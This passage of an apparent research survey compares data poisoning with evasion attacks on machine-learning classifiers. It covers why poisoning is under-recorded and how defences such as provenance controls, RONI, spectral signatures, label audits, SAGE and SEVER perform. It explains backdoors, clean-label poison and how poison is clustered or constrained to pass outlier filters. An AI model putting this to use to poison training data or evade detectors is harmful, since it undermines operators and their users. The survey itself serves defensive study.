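The phisher already gets 30% of pages through with cheap changes, so poisoning can improve little on that. Even if the planted error were certain to survive, poisoning would earn the phisher only $5,800, barely more than evasion. The malware group faces a detector that stops 98% of its altered files, and it has far more files to send, so a reusable error is worth much more to it. But evasion would be the better choice for the group if the error's chance of survival fell below about 16%.

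Delay matters a great deal in phishing. Apruzzese (2022) pointed out in a conference talk that phishing sites are short-lived and become useless once they are on a blocklist. A phisher with one page can't wait a week for a detector to retrain, but a group that puts up new pages every day could, using ordinary evasion in the meantime. Poisoning would be worthwhile for that group only if it added enough to the group's existing income to cover the extra cost.

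The quantities also depend on one another. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) reports that outlier detection easily defeats common poisoning attacks on feature selection, the step in which an algorithm picks the features it will use. An attacker who makes the poison stronger may therefore make it less likely to survive. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), a defender who suspects a backdoor will have people examine the model and will trust its classifications for the affected class less, so discovery reduces the number of later uses as well as exposing the attacker.

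### How far cheap evasion goes

The main evidence that evasion often takes little effort comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The title refers to a standard research method in which an attacker calculates how small changes to an input affect a classifier's output, then uses this to find a change that fools it. The team searched the AI Incident Database for real incidents that involved such calculations and found none.

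They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. Some detectors of this kind check whether a web page looks like a well-known brand's site (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*). In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have known for decades. A phisher can use such tricks without knowing how the detector works, or even that it uses machine learning.

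The study is good evidence that crude methods can trouble a modern commercial detector, but it provides much less evidence about poisoning. The 9,000 pages were ones that the detector had difficulty classifying, so they wouldn't include pages that it confidently passed as harmless. If someone had planted a backdoor in the detector, their pages would probably have been among those it passed. Apruzzese and colleagues also qualify their own title, saying that real attackers may compute gradients after all, but that nobody can prove it yet.

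Their other two case studies are about the attacker's effort and expenses. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of evasion by counting queries, but an attacker paying for people's time might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

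The remaining case study describes Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks on a large scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. The verdict isn't immediate, so spammers may not know which of their actions led to it. These defenses make evasion harder than it would be against a single model. They can also hinder poisoning, since corrupting one model may leave the other layers intact and the attacker may never find out whether the poison worked.

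Later publications repeat the claim that simple methods are more practical. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues write in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on a model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical against network intrusion detectors. Both rely partly on work by Apruzzese and his co-authors, so they add less support than two independent sources would.

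Evasion is harder against some classifiers than others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evading these systems is impractical, especially if the detectors keep changing. Outsiders usually can't query such a detector, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so changing one may force changes in others. These objections apply mainly to calculated attacks, not to crude ones. Still, if evasion is difficult and the detector retrains often, poisoning becomes more attractive by comparison.

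An attacker may also use neither kind of attack. Smith and Ingram (2025) observe in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that someone who has broken into a computer system can often attack its AI component more easily by conventional means than by mathematical ones. This probably reduces poisoning more than evasion, because a person who can write to a company's private training store may also be able to alter the finished model or switch it off, without waiting for retraining. This doesn't apply to someone who poisons public web pages or user feedback, because they haven't broken into anything.

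### Attackers who combine the two

Some attackers poison a classifier to make later evasion easier. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) describes an attacker who corrupts feature selection so that the classifier relies on features that are easy to change. For example, if a malware detector came to depend on a file's name, the malware's author could evade it by renaming the file. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) reports that a poisoned model and an altered input make each other more effective when they are designed together. An attacker who uses both might therefore need less poison and a smaller change to the input than either method would need alone.

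Game theory offers a way to analyse such choices, but some of the best-known models fix the type of attack in advance. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), the attacker tries to do as much damage as possible by adding up to a set number of poisoned examples. The model doesn't penalise the attacker for each example added, and it doesn't include evasion as an option. Ou (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a contest between a poisoner and a defender who filters the training data. Ou proved that the game has no equilibrium in which both sides make a fixed choice, and proposed one in which they choose at random with set probabilities. Intuitively, an attacker who knows the filter can place poison just inside its limit, and a defender who knows where the poison is can move the limit.

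The game in the first section gives the attacker a move at each stage but leaves out the costs of those moves, and researchers seldom report the figures needed to add them. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and those counted expenses but not people's time. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, notes that few works study evasion and poisoning together. The inequality can therefore explain why an attacker might prefer evasion, but nobody has the data to calculate how many do.

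### From few reports to few attacks

Suppose there are N_P causative attacks and N_E exploratory ones, and that a fraction d_P of the former and d_E of the latter enter the records. Then

$$\frac{\text{recorded causative attacks}}{\text{recorded exploratory attacks}} = \frac{N_P}{N_E}\times\frac{d_P}{d_E}$$

If there is one poisoning attack for every ten exploratory attacks, and people detect and record 5% of the former and 50% of the latter, the recorded ratio is

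$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{0.05}{0.50} = \frac{1}{100}$$

The records would understate the ratio of poisoning to exploratory attacks by a factor of 10. An analyst can correct this by multiplying the recorded ratio by d_E/d_P, which is 10 here.

The correction depends on detection rates, which are unknown. With the same records and the same 50% detection rate for exploratory attacks, a 25% rate for poisoning would imply 50 exploratory attacks for every poisoning attack, and a 0.5% rate would imply equal numbers. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they thought they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 in a way that suggested the question wasn't informative, and the researchers left them out of their analysis.

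Poisoning is probably detected less often than evasion. A failed evasion attempt leaves a rejected input in a log, and evaders usually make many attempts. If an operator had a 5% chance of noticing each of 50 independent attempts, it would have a 92% chance of noticing at least one. A successful backdoor, however, barely changes the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it produces no error to investigate until the attacker uses it.

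But that compares a failed evasion with a successful poisoning. A successful evasion may also go unnoticed, and a failed poisoning campaign can be conspicuous, as the false reports to Gmail were. The two kinds of attack look most alike when an attacker uses a backdoor. The log then contains a harmful input that the classifier passed, and an analyst who doesn't suspect the training data will probably record it as evasion, which makes the causative count one too low and the exploratory count one too high.

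### What keeps poisoning out of the records

A poisoning attack enters a public record only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to deliberate tampering and publishes the finding. If the chances of these three steps were 25%, 40% and 50%, none of which is especially low, only 5% of attacks would be recorded.

Tracing the cause of a classifier's errors may be the hardest step. Classifiers often get worse because the world has changed (practitioners call this drift) or because someone has collected or labelled data badly. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most failures of the phishing detector to natural changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. An engineer who sees errors rise therefore has good reason to suspect drift first. Retraining on fresh data may then solve the problem without anyone finding out whether there was an attack.

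In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove what caused a model's behaviour. They give the example of poisoning that affects only one subpopulation of inputs, such as mail in a particular language. A shortage of good examples in that language could produce the same errors. Even finding a malicious example in the training set doesn't prove that poisoning caused the errors, because the model may not have learned anything harmful from it.

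The evidence may also be gone by the time anyone looks for it. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. They write about AI agents, but an operator investigating a slowly poisoned classifier has the same problem, and also needs the old training data and earlier model versions.

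Companies may keep confirmed attacks to themselves. Bieringer and colleagues note that firms often withhold models and data as intellectual property, which makes it hard to share AI vulnerabilities in a form others can check. This probably affects poisoning more than evasion, because a company can document an evasion by publishing the input and the classifier's output, but to document poisoning convincingly it has to reveal something about its training data.

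Gaps in reporting distort the ratio only if they affect one kind of attack more than the other. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists both attacks on a model's integrity and manipulated inputs among the incidents that organisations lack clear ways to detect and attribute. If the detection rates for both fell by half, the recorded ratio would stay the same.

### Errors that make poisoning look commoner

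Other errors push the ratio in the opposite direction, making poisoning look too common. Spam filters and malware detectors face evasion attempts so often that hardly anyone reports individual ones to an incident database, whereas poisoning is unusual enough to attract attention. Bieringer and colleagues found that five of the nine incident collections they compared relied on public information such as research papers and news reports, which favours novel attacks over routine ones. If such a collection recorded one in every 100 poisoning attacks but only one in every 1,000 exploratory attacks, poisoning would look ten times more common, relative to exploratory attacks, than it is.

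Publicised demonstrations have a similar effect when readers mistake them for real attacks. So does using the word "poisoning" loosely for planted text that no model trains on, or for bad data that nobody tampered with.

False reports also distort the correction for missed attacks, so analysts have to remove them before applying it. Suppose there are 1,000 poisoning attacks and 10,000 exploratory ones, a ratio of 1 to 10, with the same detection rates of 5% and 50% as before. The records would contain 50 poisoning attacks and 5,000 exploratory ones. If they also contained 50 cases of bad data labelled as poisoning, the recorded ratio would be 1 to 50 instead of 1 to 100, which is closer to the true ratio. But an analyst who then multiplied it by 10 to correct for missed attacks would get 1 to 5, twice the true ratio, because the correction multiplies the false cases along with the real ones.

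### Rare, or under-recorded?

Besides the small number of reports, there are two reasons to believe that poisoning is rare. Many attackers can get what they want through evasion, which takes little effort, and few organisations in the 2023 survey gave outsiders direct access to training data. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this limited access may help explain why researchers have found so few incidents.

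Few failed poisoning attempts are publicly known, which also suggests that poisoning is uncommon. Poisoning attacks are sensitive to details of training that an attacker usually can't see, so many real attempts should fail. If thousands of people were trying, operators should find many bursts of false reports and doctored files. This argument is strongest for spam feedback and malware sharing, where the known attempts involved many submissions to operators that were watching for abuse. It is weaker for web data, because a few hundred strange pages that had no effect on a model would look like other junk in a crawl.

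Poisoning attacks may be under-recorded because few people have looked in a way that would find a competent one. Many developers train on data from public sources or adapt models that others have trained, and a backdoor in either could stay hidden until someone used it. Experiments suggest that planting one may take only a small number of examples. None of this is evidence that such attacks have happened, but it does mean that a lack of reports is little evidence that they haven't.

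The two explanations may be right about different kinds of attacker. The economic argument is strong for a spammer or phisher who needs quick results, and poisoning by such attackers is probably uncommon outside services that learn from user reports. The argument is much weaker for a patient attacker, such as an intelligence agency, that has a valuable target and strong reasons to avoid discovery. There may be few such attackers, but the records are least informative about them.

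### Frequency and harm

A classifier's operator also needs to know how much damage each kind of attack does. Suppose that ten evasion attacks each get 20 harmful inputs past a classifier before the operator blocks them, while one backdoor gets 2,000 past it. Poisoning then accounts for only one of the 11 attacks but 2,000 of the 2,200 harmful inputs, or 91%. A backdoor in a widely used pretrained model could do even more damage, because it might work against many classifiers built on that model.

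The result depends on how long each method lasts. Evasion tricks are reusable too, and the ones in the phishing study had worked for decades. A fixed trigger becomes riskier with use, because an operator that finds one example can search its logs for the rest. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, and a trigger is such a mark. A single exploratory attack can also cost its victim a lot, as the face-recognition fraud against a tax authority did.

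The records also depend on what counts as one attack. Bieringer and colleagues point out that attacks on AI may occur query by query, so one campaign could produce a great many incidents. If an analyst counts every evasive message separately but counts a backdoor once, however often the attacker uses it, exploratory attacks will look far more common. Counting campaigns gives a fairer comparison of how often people attack, though counting the harmful inputs that got through comes closer to measuring damage.

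### Measurements that would settle more

Operators could estimate their detection rates by staging attacks. One team would secretly add poison to a copy of the training pipeline and send evasive inputs to a test version of the classifier, while another team monitored as usual. If the monitors caught 2 of 40 poisoning attacks and 20 of 40 evasions, the estimated rates would be 5% and 50%. The sample would be too small for a precise correction, because the 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 40 runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Even if the 50% were exact, the correction factor could be anywhere between about 3 and 80. Staged attacks would also measure only how well the monitors catch methods that the attacking team thought of.

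Audits of randomly chosen pipelines would not depend on which incidents happened to come to light. Auditors would check where the training data came from, look for tampering, and retrain without suspicious examples to see whether the classifier's behaviour changed. Suppose they examined 300 pipelines and found no poisoning. If they could recognise every case, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such pipelines were poisoned, but if they could recognise only one case in 20, the limit would be about 20%. An audit therefore also needs staged attacks, to measure what share of cases its auditors miss.

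Researchers could test the economic explanation directly by recording the hours and money that attacks take, including failed attempts, and by tracking what criminals charge for accounts, false reports and doctored files. Apruzzese and colleagues also call for forensic methods that could show whether someone had calculated an evasive input. Similar methods for training data would help to distinguish poisoning from drift. If operators adopted them and reports of poisoning rose sharply while the time and money it takes stayed the same, that would suggest poisoning had been under-recorded. If thorough searches kept finding little, the case that poisoning is rare would be much stronger.

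## Controlling and screening the training data

An operator can restrict who can add data to the training set, or search the data for poison before training on it. Restrictions need no statistics and work much the same way for a spam filter as for an image classifier. Much of the official advice on restrictions comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

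### Controls that need no statistics

A provenance record shows where an example came from and who has changed it since. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter, so that nobody, including an insider, can change stored examples unnoticed. The records also let an operator who discovers a malicious source remove everything it supplied. But they don't show whether an example was submitted honestly, since a spammer's false "not spam" report can have an accurate provenance record.

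If downloaders check the hashes published by a dataset's curator, an attacker gains nothing by buying an expired domain and replacing its pictures. A digital signature on the dataset also shows who approved it. The agencies want operators to check the training database's certificate before each run and abort the run if the check fails. These checks don't catch poison that was there when the curator computed the hash, and they don't help with a fresh crawl of the web, which has no earlier approved version to compare with.

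Access limits keep intruders and most employees from writing to the training store, but they don't stop outsiders from poisoning data that the pipeline is meant to collect from them, such as spam reports, shared malware samples and public web pages.

For those routes, an operator can cap how much any one account or network address contributes, as Bursztein advised after the attacks on Gmail. A cap stops an attacker with a single account but not one who buys more. It also helps much less against attacks that need few examples. With a limit of ten examples per account, 1,000 false reports would take 100 accounts, but the 32 examples that planted a backdoor in Bowers and colleagues' safety classifier would take only four. For crawled data, the agencies similarly suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The owner of one expired domain couldn't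 meet that condition, though someone with pages on many sites could. The rule would probably also exclude a lot of good data, since many pictures appear in only one place.

Delay works against attackers who can't keep their poison in place for long. The agencies suggest that sites like Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or freeze edits before a snapshot until editors have reviewed them, so that a well-timed edit doesn't get in just because nobody had time to remove it. The agencies acknowledge that edits reviewers don't recognise as malicious still get through. Delay also makes a spam filter slower to learn about new spam.

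Double labelling makes sabotage by a hired labeller harder. Suppose an attacker controls 3% of the labellers, the operator gives each example to two labellers at random, and a trusted supervisor settles any disagreement. Both labellers would be working for the attacker on only 0.09% of examples, or 45 in a set of 50,000, compared with 1,500 under single labelling. However, the operator pays for twice as much labelling, and the second label does not protect against clean-label poison. The labels must also be independent, and in 2013 some of the many opinions that antivirus companies had on each file were copied.

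Finally, an operator can keep a trusted set of examples that it has verified and doesn't train on. Testing on this set should reveal an attack that lowers overall accuracy, but not a backdoor. Verifying the examples is also hard. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had slightly altered pixels and correct labels. In the same study, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detection method perform worse than a random baseline.

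Operators that adapt someone else's model can't apply most of these controls themselves. The agencies advise them to ask the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate gives limited assurance, because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

Some of the agencies' other advice is weaker. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poison when there are few poisoned examples. This should help against an attack on overall accuracy, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest it would do little against a backdoor. The agencies also say a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack. An operator relying on this rule would tend to overlook a gradual attack such as the Boiling Frog.

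### Rejecting examples that reduce accuracy

Because the controls leave gaps, Vassilev and colleagues recommend combining them with screening, which they call data sanitisation. One of the earliest screening methods is RONI, which stands for "reject on negative impact". (Vassilev and colleagues expand it as "Region of Non-Interest", but that isn't what its inventors called it.) Nelson and colleagues designed it for SpamBayes, as a defence against their own dictionary attack. It tests each new message as follows:

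1. Draw a training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50 from mail that the filter already has.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, average the results, and reject the message if the average is above a threshold.

The training set is deliberately small so that any harm from the new message, which is one of 21 examples, is easy to see. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, the effect of a single message would usually be too small to measure.

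RONI greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, mentioned in the first section, screening the training data with RONI made SpamBayes misclassify more legitimate mail even when there was no attack, though it also caught more spam.

RONI assumes that a poisoned example does visible harm on its own to inputs like those in the test set. A focused attack doesn't meet that condition because it harms one future message that the operator doesn't have yet. A backdoor doesn't meet it either, because it harms only inputs with the trigger. An attack that works through the combined effect of many examples may also pass, since RONI tests examples one at a time.

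Computing time also limits screening. Training a word-counting filter on 20 messages takes almost no time, but screening 50,000 images for a deep network would take at least 250,000 training runs. A network trained on only 20 images also wouldn't be a useful guide to one trained on the full set.

### Removing outliers, and poison designed to pass

Screening is much faster if the operator scores each example on how unusual it looks and removes the highest-scoring ones before training. The reasoning is that poison has to differ from clean data to change the classifier. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that this screening worked against every existing attack they tried. They then designed poison to pass five common filters.

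| Filter | What it measures | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the average of the example's class | The attacker keeps every example within the limit |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line joining the averages of the two classes | The attacker keeps every example within the limit |
| Loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits the example | Clustered poison gives the model a reason to fit it |
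| SVD | How much of the example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary | Clustered poison can become one of those directions |
| k-NN | Distance to the fifth-nearest example | Each poisoned example has others close by |

An attacker can evade the last three filters by clustering the poisoned examples, because the defender fits these filters to data that already include the poison. A single odd example looks suspicious, but several in the same place make one another look normal. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken the attack on two-class support vector machines or logistic regression. If the set of examples that the filter accepts is fixed and convex (without dents or holes), the attacker can achieve any result with two distinct poisoned examples, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary. The defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker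 can get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

Clustering the poison doesn't help the attacker get past the L2 and slab filters, because they rely on class averages, which a small amount of poison barely moves. Instead, the attacker restricts the search in the two-level problem described earlier to examples the filter would accept. The filter's limits hardly change as the attacker adjusts the poison, which makes this search easier.

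The defender in these experiments removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. On a set of Enron emails, where the poison amounted to about 124 messages, a linear support vector machine's error rose from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The filter removes 5% of each class whatever the data contain, so if all the poison passes, it deletes only clean data.

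These figures are for an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure. Koh and colleagues attacked only linear classifiers, so the figures don't apply to deep networks. They also considered only automatic filters, and a person might have noticed that a poisoned email was a list of unrelated words. But the experiments show that a filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who had planned for it.

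Koh and colleagues also warn against defending a classifier by increasing the penalty for complicated rules, because this can make poisoning more effective. A larger penalty limits how much any one example can influence the classifier, but it also makes the classifier less able to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its other predictions.

### Clustering and spectral signatures

Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how similar the content of two images is, so defenders often train a network on the suspect data and examine the features it computes, one class at a time. If some images are in a class only because they carry a trigger, the network may represent them differently from the rest.

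Activation clustering splits the examples in each class into two groups by their features in the network's last layers, and treats the smaller group as poisoned. This relies on poisoned examples forming a group of their own. Most classes can also be split in two for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as whether a deer was photographed in snow or in grass, so a defender who always removes the smaller group will lose a lot of good data.

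Spectral signatures use a single direction instead of two groups. Let φ(x) be the features of example x, and μ their average over the class. The defender finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the class varies most, and gives each example the score

$$s(x) = \big(v \cdot (\varphi(x) - \mu)\big)^2$$

The direction v is the top singular direction of the centred features, which is also their first principal component. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, then trains a new network on the rest.

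Suppose a class contains ten examples with two features each. Four genuine examples are at (0, 1), four are at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones are at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). Relative to that average, the genuine examples are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the poisoned ones are at (4, 0). The squares of the first feature add up to 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40, and those of the second add up to 8, so v points along the first feature. Each poisoned example scores 16 and each genuine one scores 1. Removing the two highest-scoring examples leaves only the genuine ones.

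If the poisoned examples are at (2, 0) instead, the average becomes (0.4, 0). The squared deviations from the average now add up to 6.4 for the first feature and still add up to 8 for the second, so the top direction is the second feature. The genuine examples all score 1 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the defender would remove only genuine examples.

The method therefore assumes that poison causes more variation than the natural differences within the class. In this example, if a share p of the class is poisoned, this holds only if the poison is more than 1/√p away from the genuine examples. That distance is about 2.2 when 20% of the class is poisoned, but 10 when 1% is. This fits Vassilev and colleagues' observation that screening for backdoors works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the training data. An attacker who uses less poison, or makes it less distinctive,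 is more likely to get past the screening, although the backdoor may also be weaker.

Both methods failed against Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor, in which correctly labelled harmless files carry the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also make the more general point that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. A network learns to treat a yellow square as a sign of one class just as it learns any other reliable clue. A defender therefore has to assume in advance how poison differs from clean data, and an attacker who knows that assumption can try to get around it.

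### Auditing labels with an independent model

Dey and Islam used the label-only backdoor described earlier to find out why methods that examine a network's features often work poorly. They suspected the cause was that training has already fitted the network to the wrong labels by the time the defender examines it.

To test this, they kept the same check, which compares an image's label with the labels of the most similar images, and changed only the features. They scored how well the check ranked the wrong labels, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For an attack that makes the classifier mistake dogs for cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never been trained on these labels. As a control, they trained the original type of network on correct labels, and the check scored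 0.995 with its features. The damage therefore came from training on the poisoned labels, not from the network's design.

Their best audit in these tests averages the DINOv2 features of each class. It flags an image that matches another class's average much better than the average of its labeled class. Wrong labels distort these averages, so the audit recalculates each one without the fifth of the class's images that are furthest from it.

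The table shows how many of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images each method had to delete to catch at least 90% of the 1,500 wrong labels. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures to be less sensitive to extreme values.

| Method | Trucks mistaken for deer: images deleted | Correctly labelled images among them | Dogs mistaken for cats: images deleted | Correctly labelled images among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
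| Spectral signatures | 12,500 | 11,145 | Caught only 76% after deleting half | – |
| Activation clustering | 10,000 | 8,630 | 25,001 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 8,555 | Caught only 85% after deleting half | – |
| Class averages on DINOv2 features | 1,419 | 69 | 3,432 | 2,082 |

In practice, a defender wouldn't know when a method had caught 90% of the wrong labels. With a threshold that a defender could set, the audit caught 91% of them in the truck attack but only 68% in the dog attack.

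Dey and Islam also retrained the classifier on the remaining images. After the audit deleted 2,981 images, the truck attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.2%. SPECTRE also stopped that attack, but it deleted 10,000 images and left accuracy at 90.9%. Both defenses worked less well against the dog attack, whose success rate fell from 94.7% to 24.3% with the audit and to 51.3% with SPECTRE. Even a network trained on correct labels mistakes about 6% of dogs with the trigger for cats. Dogs look more like cats than trucks look like deer, so the attacker can relabel some dogs without making them stand out.

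Better features don't improve every method. When Dey and Islam applied activation clustering to DINOv2 features, it did worse on the dog attack than before. Activation clustering looks for a separate group within a class rather than comparing each image with its label. That group forms as the poisoned network learns the backdoor. DINOv2 hasn't learned the backdoor, so its features may not contain such a group.

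A good detection score also did not reliably mean that the retrained classifier was safe. Confident Learning, a published method for finding label errors, ranked the wrong labels in the dog attack slightly better overall than the class-average audit did (0.959 compared with 0.951). But after the same number of deletions, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% with the audit. The ranking score covers all 50,000 images, but the defender deletes only the few thousand ranked highest.

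The class-average audit was also the easiest to evade. When an attacker chose wrong labels to evade it, it found only 1.4% of them, while the simpler check of neighbouring labels found 58.5%. But evading an audit weakened the attack. In a further test, where attackers tried to hide from one of the two audits, the backdoor worked on only 14% to 24% of triggered images after screening. The deletions accounted for just four or five percentage points of the reduction, and most of the rest occurred because attackers had to avoid the most useful wrong labels.

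The audit added about 8% to the classifier's training time, while SPECTRE doubled it because the defender had to train a poisoned network first. But all of this evidence comes from one dataset, whose classes DINOv2 already recognises well. Medical scans might not form such neat groups in DINOv2's features, and a malware detector would need a different model.

### Cleaning from a few verified examples

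Label audits can't find clean-label poison. Han and colleagues propose a method, SAGE, that can be used if an expert has already identified a few poisoned examples. For CIFAR-10, it needs only two verified clean images from each of the ten classes and two verified poisoned images, 22 in total.

SAGE uses a separate network, trained on a different set of images, to measure how similar two pictures are. Let sim(i, j) be the similarity between a training image i and a verified image j, and let gⱼ be 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

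$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

where τ sets how much more the closest matches count. The defender deletes every image with a value of at least 0.5. SAGE fits nothing to the 22 images themselves, so it can't overfit them, as an ordinary classifier trained on so few examples would.

The table gives results for one version of the gradient-matching attack, with 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. The other defences are published methods that don't need verified examples of poisoned data.

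| Defence | Images deleted | Poisoned images among them | Attack success rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found nearly all the poison and also removed about 417 clean images, less than 1% of the training set. EPIC removed 40% of the set but missed most of the poison.

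The last two columns are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN deleted only 225 images and left 461 of the 500 poisoned images in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10% and accuracy dropped by almost five points. Deletion alone probably can't explain either change. The defended networks may have been trained differently from the undefended one, which would also explain some of the protection credited to SAGE. The counts of deleted images are therefore better evidence for SAGE than the success rates.

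Results were mixed against backdoors whose poisoned examples have correct labels. SAGE reduced the success rate of one attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 13%, but that of another, Wicked-Blended, only from 94% to 46%. Activation clustering reduced Narcissus's success rate to 4%, but it lowered accuracy by about five points and had almost no effect on Wicked-BadNets (89%, compared with 90% without a defence). A method called FLARE kept the success rates of all four backdoors that Han and colleagues tested to about 10% or less, but it deleted so much good data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

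The clean examples have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE deleted between 1,500 and 2,200 good images. They didn't test what happens if an expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one.

Finding the two poisoned examples may require checking many images. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, an inspector who recognised every poisoned image would have to check about 200 random images to find two, and one who missed 86% of them, like the annotators in the earlier study, would have to check more than 1,400. The method is therefore most practical after an incident, when investigators already have some poisoned examples.

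SAGE also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the examples already found. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, which would probably make them less effective, but Han and colleagues haven't tested this. More varied poison could also be easier to catch with a nearest-neighbour filter, which Koh and colleagues evaded by clustering theirs. Using both methods might therefore restrict an attacker more than using either alone, but none of these studies tested the combination.

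## Training methods that limit the effect of poisoned data

Screening usually misses some poisoned examples, so several training methods try to limit the harm those examples do. Some of these methods are certified defences, which come with a proof that poisoning below a stated size can't change a given prediction, or that it can't push the classifier's loss above a stated bound.

### Removing examples that pull the same way

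Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed judging each training example by its gradient, or how it pulls on the classifier's parameters, instead of by how unusual it looks. To do much damage, poisoned examples need large gradients that point in roughly the same direction. SEVER looks for them as follows:

1. Train the classifier as usual on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters.
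3. Score each gradient by how far it lies from the average along the direction in which the gradients vary most, as in spectral signatures.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

The proof assumes that the gradients of clean examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and that there are enough clean examples to represent the true population. If a share p of the training set is poisoned, SEVER then has at least a 90% chance of finding parameters where the gradient of the true average loss is no larger than the order of

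$$\sigma\sqrt{p}$$

Quadrupling the amount of poison therefore only doubles the bound. The bound also doesn't grow with the number of features. This matters for a spam filter that tracks thousands of words, because simple outlier removal gets weaker as features are added.

A small gradient means that the loss is close to the lowest possible if the classifier is linear and the loss is convex (its graph has a single valley). A deep network can reach a small gradient at a point where the loss is nearly flat but the classifier may still be poor. The guarantee also covers only average loss, so a classifier can satisfy it and still contain a backdoor.

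Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a support vector machine trained on Enron emails, using the attack that Koh and colleagues designed to get past outlier filters. They tried 96 settings of the attack. With poison equal to 1% of the clean data, SEVER's worst-case error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences and 3% without poison.

With 3% poison, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5%. The classifier had fitted some of the poisoned emails correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero, so SEVER could detect them only after it had removed other poisoned emails and retrained. A third round of removal brought the error down to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused trouble. But the researchers added that round after seeing the failures, and they used the true amount of poison to set the number of removals. A real defender would have to guess how many rounds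 to run and how many emails to remove.

### A bound on the average loss

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated how much damage the worst possible attack could do to a learner that removes outliers before training. Suppose there are n clean examples, the attacker adds pn more, and the filter accepts only examples in a set F. For any classifier f, the average loss after the attack is at most about

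$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in \text{clean}} \ell(y, f(x)) \;+\; p\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(y, f(x))$$

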